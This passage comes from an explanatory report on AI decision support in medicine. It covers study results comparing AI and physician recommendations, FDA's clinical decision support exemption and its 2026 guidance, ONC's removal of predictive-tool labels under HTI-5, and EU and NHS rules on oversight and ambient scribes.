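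The researchers compared the software's first recommendations with the physicians' final ones in 461 visits for common complaints such as coughs and urinary symptoms. Expert physicians rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the treating physicians' in 67.1%. They rated 2.8% of the AI's recommendations as potentially harmful, compared with 4.6% of the treating physicians'.

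Physicians may never have seen the AI's recommendations, because they had to scroll down to reach them and nobody recorded whether they did. The results therefore don't establish that physicians made good advice worse. Caroline Goldzweig, one of the study's senior authors, called this its "major uncertainty" in a statement quoted in ConsultantLive's *Cedars-Sinai Study Finds AI Tool Could Improve Care*. Moving the advice up the screen could help if physicians didn't scroll, but would achieve little if they read it and disagreed. For the same reason, it is unclear whether the AI influenced physicians in the 56.8% of visits in which both made the same recommendations.

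The ratings may also favour the AI. The raters knew which recommendations came from the AI. K Health paid for the study and supplied staff who helped with the rating. The sample left out 133 visits in which the software gave no advice because it could not determine with confidence how urgent the case was.

Physicians had an advantage when the patient's story changed. Some patients mentioned a recent COVID-19 infection only during the video call, or contradicted what they had told the software about being short of breath. Such changes were the main reason the physician was rated higher in about 6% of the 111 visits where the ratings differed and at least one recommendation was inadequate or harmful. The raters could spot these changes because they read both the chat and the transcript of the call. If neither the software nor the physician asked about a symptom, the raters could not count the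 omission against either.

### Longer histories and missing questions

The alternative to an AI interview is usually a short visit, which also leaves questions unasked. Brodeur and colleagues cite research showing that physicians often miss important parts of the history and interrupt patients within seconds. Physicians who rated AMIE's chats in Boston found few serious gaps. They judged the medical history inadequate in two of the 98 cases, the family history in four and the medication history in one. Two other patients wanted help with something different from the complaint in their chart, which a clinician with ten minutes might not have discovered.

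If a clinician sees the patient afterwards, the two sets of questions can add up:

share of questions asked = 1 − (share the AI misses × share the clinician misses)

In the simulated scenarios, AMIE covered 64.2% of the red flags and the early-career physicians covered 40.0%. Together they would cover about 79%, assuming the physician is as likely to ask about a symptom AMIE missed as about any other. If reading a transcript that looks complete halves that chance, they would cover 71%, which is still more than either alone.

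When the physician only reviews the transcript, coverage stays at 64%. Physicians covered 40%, but they were typing under unfamiliar rules. If a doctor would cover 60% in an ordinary visit, AMIE's advantage shrinks to four percentage points. A doctor in an ordinary visit can also see that Mrs Hall is limping.

A reviewer could reduce the loss by first reading only the patient's main complaint and writing down the few questions she most wants answered. For Mrs Hall's breathlessness, most doctors would probably ask about her legs. Software could then mark which questions the interview covered and send the rest to the patient. None of these studies tested this approach, which would use up some of the time the interview saved and would work only if the patient replied before the reviewer had to decide.

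## Rules on whether a clinician can check the basis of a recommendation

A physician who reviews an AMIE interview can read the conversation that led to its diagnoses, but a physician who sees only a sepsis score cannot check what it was based on. In the US, this difference affects how the law treats the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and can require a company to show that a device is safe and effective before selling it. Decision-support software can fall outside this regulation if, among other conditions, the clinician can check the basis of its recommendations.

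### The four conditions

Congress created the exemption in December 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software has to meet all four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or in general.
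3. Its purpose is to support a health care professional, or make recommendations to her, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose is to let her "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on them when she makes a decision about a patient.

The first condition excludes software that reads Mrs Hall's X-ray, although software that reads only the radiologist's report might qualify. The third condition excludes software that advises patients directly, such as AMIE, which discussed possible diagnoses with patients in Boston. Hospitals can still use software that fails a condition, but the FDA then regulates it as a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls such software "device" decision support.

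Developers usually decide for themselves whether their product meets the conditions. A hospital may therefore buy an exempt product that FDA has never examined.

### What FDA changed in 2026

FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in guidance, which is not legally binding. It published one version in September 2022 and a revision on 6 January 2026. FDA (2026) replaced that revision on 29 January.

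| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended diagnosis or treatment | Fails the third condition | FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Risk score for a specific disease | Fails the third condition | No general exclusion, but the other conditions still apply |
| Advice for time-critical decisions | Fails the third condition | May fail the fourth condition |
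| Summaries | Can qualify if they present ordinary medical information and meet the other conditions | The same, and FDA will not enforce the device rules for some draft radiology summaries that include one diagnosis |

The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the 2022 guidance required exempt software to offer a list of treatments. FDA was concerned about automation bias and expected clinicians to think more independently if they had to choose among options. The sepsis treatment experiment gives that view little support, since physicians did better with one recommendation than with a list of options to avoid. But the new policy might not cover the software in that experiment, because the decisions were urgent and sometimes had more than one appropriate answer.

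The policy on single recommendations is also weaker than an exemption. FDA still considers the software a device but chooses not to enforce the rules, and it could reverse that choice by issuing new guidance.

In 2022, FDA wrote that software giving a "risk probability or risk score" for a specific disease did not meet the third condition. It has since dropped this general exclusion, which probably matters most for decisions that aren't urgent, such as whether to prescribe a statin to someone with a high ten-year risk of a heart attack. A sepsis score still has to pass the test for urgent decisions.

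FDA has moved that test within its guidance, but its overall policy on urgent decisions is the same. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that FDA now treats urgency as a reason a clinician may be unable to review the basis of advice. This makes more sense than the old approach, because a doctor with two minutes can't read a page of reasons. But FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical".

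According to Frier Levitt, another law firm, FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by identifying the software's intended use, the patients it is meant for and the inputs it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The output should include information specific to the patient, according to National Law Review.

### The test applied to Mrs Hall

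Suppose the ranked list on Mrs Hall's screen gave reasons, such as "3. Pulmonary embolism: long drive, swollen calf, fast heart rate". It would probably meet the third condition. CITI Program, which trains researchers, says FDA's examples include prioritised lists of possible diagnoses. Software that used a single heart rate reading should also meet the first condition, but software that used a continuous trace from a monitor might not.

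The reasons also help the list meet the fourth condition, since the doctor can check each one against the patient. But they may not explain the ranking, because an LLM can write plausible reasons that had little to do with how it ordered the diagnoses. The list could also fail the condition if the case is urgent. A clot in the lung needs immediate attention, so FDA might regulate the software in an emergency department but exempt it in a clinic that sees patients with coughs lasting months.

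A display that reads "Sepsis risk 4 out of 10" gives the doctor no basis to review, so it fails the fourth condition. Adding the measurements behind the score, as TREWS does, would let the doctor see what raised it. But FDA would probably still regulate the software because sepsis needs rapid treatment. Its 2022 guidance lists software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as an example of a device.

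The one-line chart summary is the hardest to classify. It displays medical information, as the second condition requires, but it makes no explicit recommendation, so the fourth condition has little to apply to. If the software added "probable pneumonia, continue antibiotics", the doctor would need to be able to review the basis for that advice. Links to the cough, the fever and the X-ray report might satisfy FDA, but none of them would lead her to the calf measurement. The test concerns the support for what the software presents, so it offers little protection against omitted details.

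### Being able to check and checking

A developer can meet the fourth condition even if few doctors ever look at the basis, because the law only requires that the software be intended to let them. For an error to be caught this way, three things have to happen:

chance of catching an error = chance that the doctor opens the basis × chance that the basis reveals the error × chance that she recognises it

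Suppose 10% of doctors open the explanation for a recommendation, the explanation reveals 80% of errors, and doctors recognise 60% of the errors it reveals. They would catch about 5% of errors. The law mainly affects the share of errors an explanation reveals. Raising that share to 100% would increase the proportion caught to only 6%, while getting half of doctors to open the existing explanation would increase it to 24%.

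Clinicians who used TREWS had little time to explore its list of inputs, and the reports on linked chart summaries gave no figures for how often doctors opened the links. Checking the basis of a recommendation can also mislead a doctor, as CORA's citations seem to have done.

The condition is still useful because it gives a doctor who already doubts a recommendation a way to check it, and a developer who has to show the basis may notice problems in it first. But meeting the condition doesn't show that clinicians catch the software's mistakes.

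### Labels for predictive tools

A second set of US rules covers health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs a voluntary certification programme. Medicare reduces payments to many providers that don't use certified products, which gives hospitals a strong reason to buy them. More than 96% of US hospitals used certified products when ONC finalised an earlier rule, HTI-1, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

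From January 2025, HTI-1 required certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis score, to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. The resulting label, often called a model card, covered who developed and paid for the tool, the data it was trained on, its known risks and how well it performed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Developers also had to assess and manage the tool's risks.

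HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users could see this information directly, click through to it or follow a link to another site. The rule required some entries only "when available", including results from outside validation and from the hospital's own patients. These may be the most important entries for a sepsis score, because the first Epic model performed worse in outside tests than the company had reported.

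These labels describe the tool in general, whereas FDA's fourth condition is about the basis of a recommendation for a particular patient. A label might show that a sepsis model used antibiotics as an input, but not that Mrs Hall's alert depended on antibiotics her family doctor had prescribed on a guess.

#### The proposal and the final rule

On 29 December 2025, HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), known as HTI-5, proposed removing the labels. It would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared on 28 October 2026. It removes only 14 criteria but, as proposed, drops the source attributes and the risk management requirement. Both changes take effect on 28 December 2026.

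ONC had also proposed ending its requirement for safety-enhanced design. Under this requirement, developers applied user-centred design to functions such as ordering drugs, then tested the finished product by having representative users do set tasks, and reported the results. Such tests can reveal that users overlook a warning or misread a number. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that ONC kept the requirement only as an attestation. Developers must still declare that they meet it, but certification no longer requires them to run the final tests or report the results.

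#### The department's reasons

ONC's main argument about the labels is that most clinical users did not engage with them, according to developers. Nonalgorithmic gives two further reasons: the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The department estimates that HTI-5 as a whole will save $1.55 billion.

ONC also expects developers to put the savings into innovation instead of lower prices, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC argues that hospitals already pay for the functions it no longer requires, and that separate charges would at least make the cost visible.

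The argument that few people use the labels is reasonable for bedside doctors, because a doctor deciding whether a patient has sepsis has no use for a description of the training data. But the evidence came from developers, who had to pay for the labels and so had an interest in showing that nobody used them.

#### The critics' case

The department received more than 6,400 comments on the proposal as a whole, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association supported other parts of the proposal but wanted ONC to leave the decision-support requirements unchanged. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of commenters on the labels opposed removing them. Some pointed out that the labels' main readers are the hospital staff who choose software and monitor its safety.

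This is a strong objection, because one person at a hospital can use a label to protect thousands of patients. If she learns from it that a sepsis model has never been tested outside the company that made it, she can ask for a local trial before any doctor sees a score. Counting how often doctors open the label would not capture that benefit.

The argument that FDA is responsible for safety also has a gap. Nonalgorithmic notes that many decision-support tools in health records fall outside FDA's device review. Some are exempt because clinicians can supposedly review the basis of the tools' advice, yet ONC is dropping its labels partly because clinicians didn't read them. Developers who rely on the exemption must still meet FDA's fourth condition, but they don't have to show this to FDA in advance.

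Hospitals can write the 31 attributes into their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and developers can keep providing them voluntarily. A large hospital system can probably negotiate such contracts more easily than a small rural hospital can. Some commenters feared that developers would sell the removed functions back as premium features.

Nonalgorithmic also suggests that hospitals record how often staff override alerts or reverse an AI's output, and how long each review takes. Its example is a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the figure to 84%. Clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests the AI had not. These decisions were about coverage rather than diagnosis, but a hospital could collect similar figures for its sepsis alerts to find out whether anyone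 is checking them.

### Europe and the NHS

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

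This goes further than the US exemption because it covers the reader's behaviour as well as the information on the screen. But awareness may not be enough, since flawed advice still lowered the scores of the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistan trial. Article 14 has also not yet taken effect. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

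NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, published in April 2025, distinguishes scribes that only transcribe speech from those that use generative AI to summarise it. A product that only transcribes is unlikely to count as a medical device, because a clinician can easily check a transcript, but one that also summarises probably does count.

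For a scribe, this is a better dividing line than whether the software makes a recommendation. The words "calf strain" in Mrs Hall's draft note are not a recommendation, but they have already changed the evidence. Under the guidance, clinicians are also expected to review the draft before they act on it, which is easier for the doctor who held the consultation than for a later reader.
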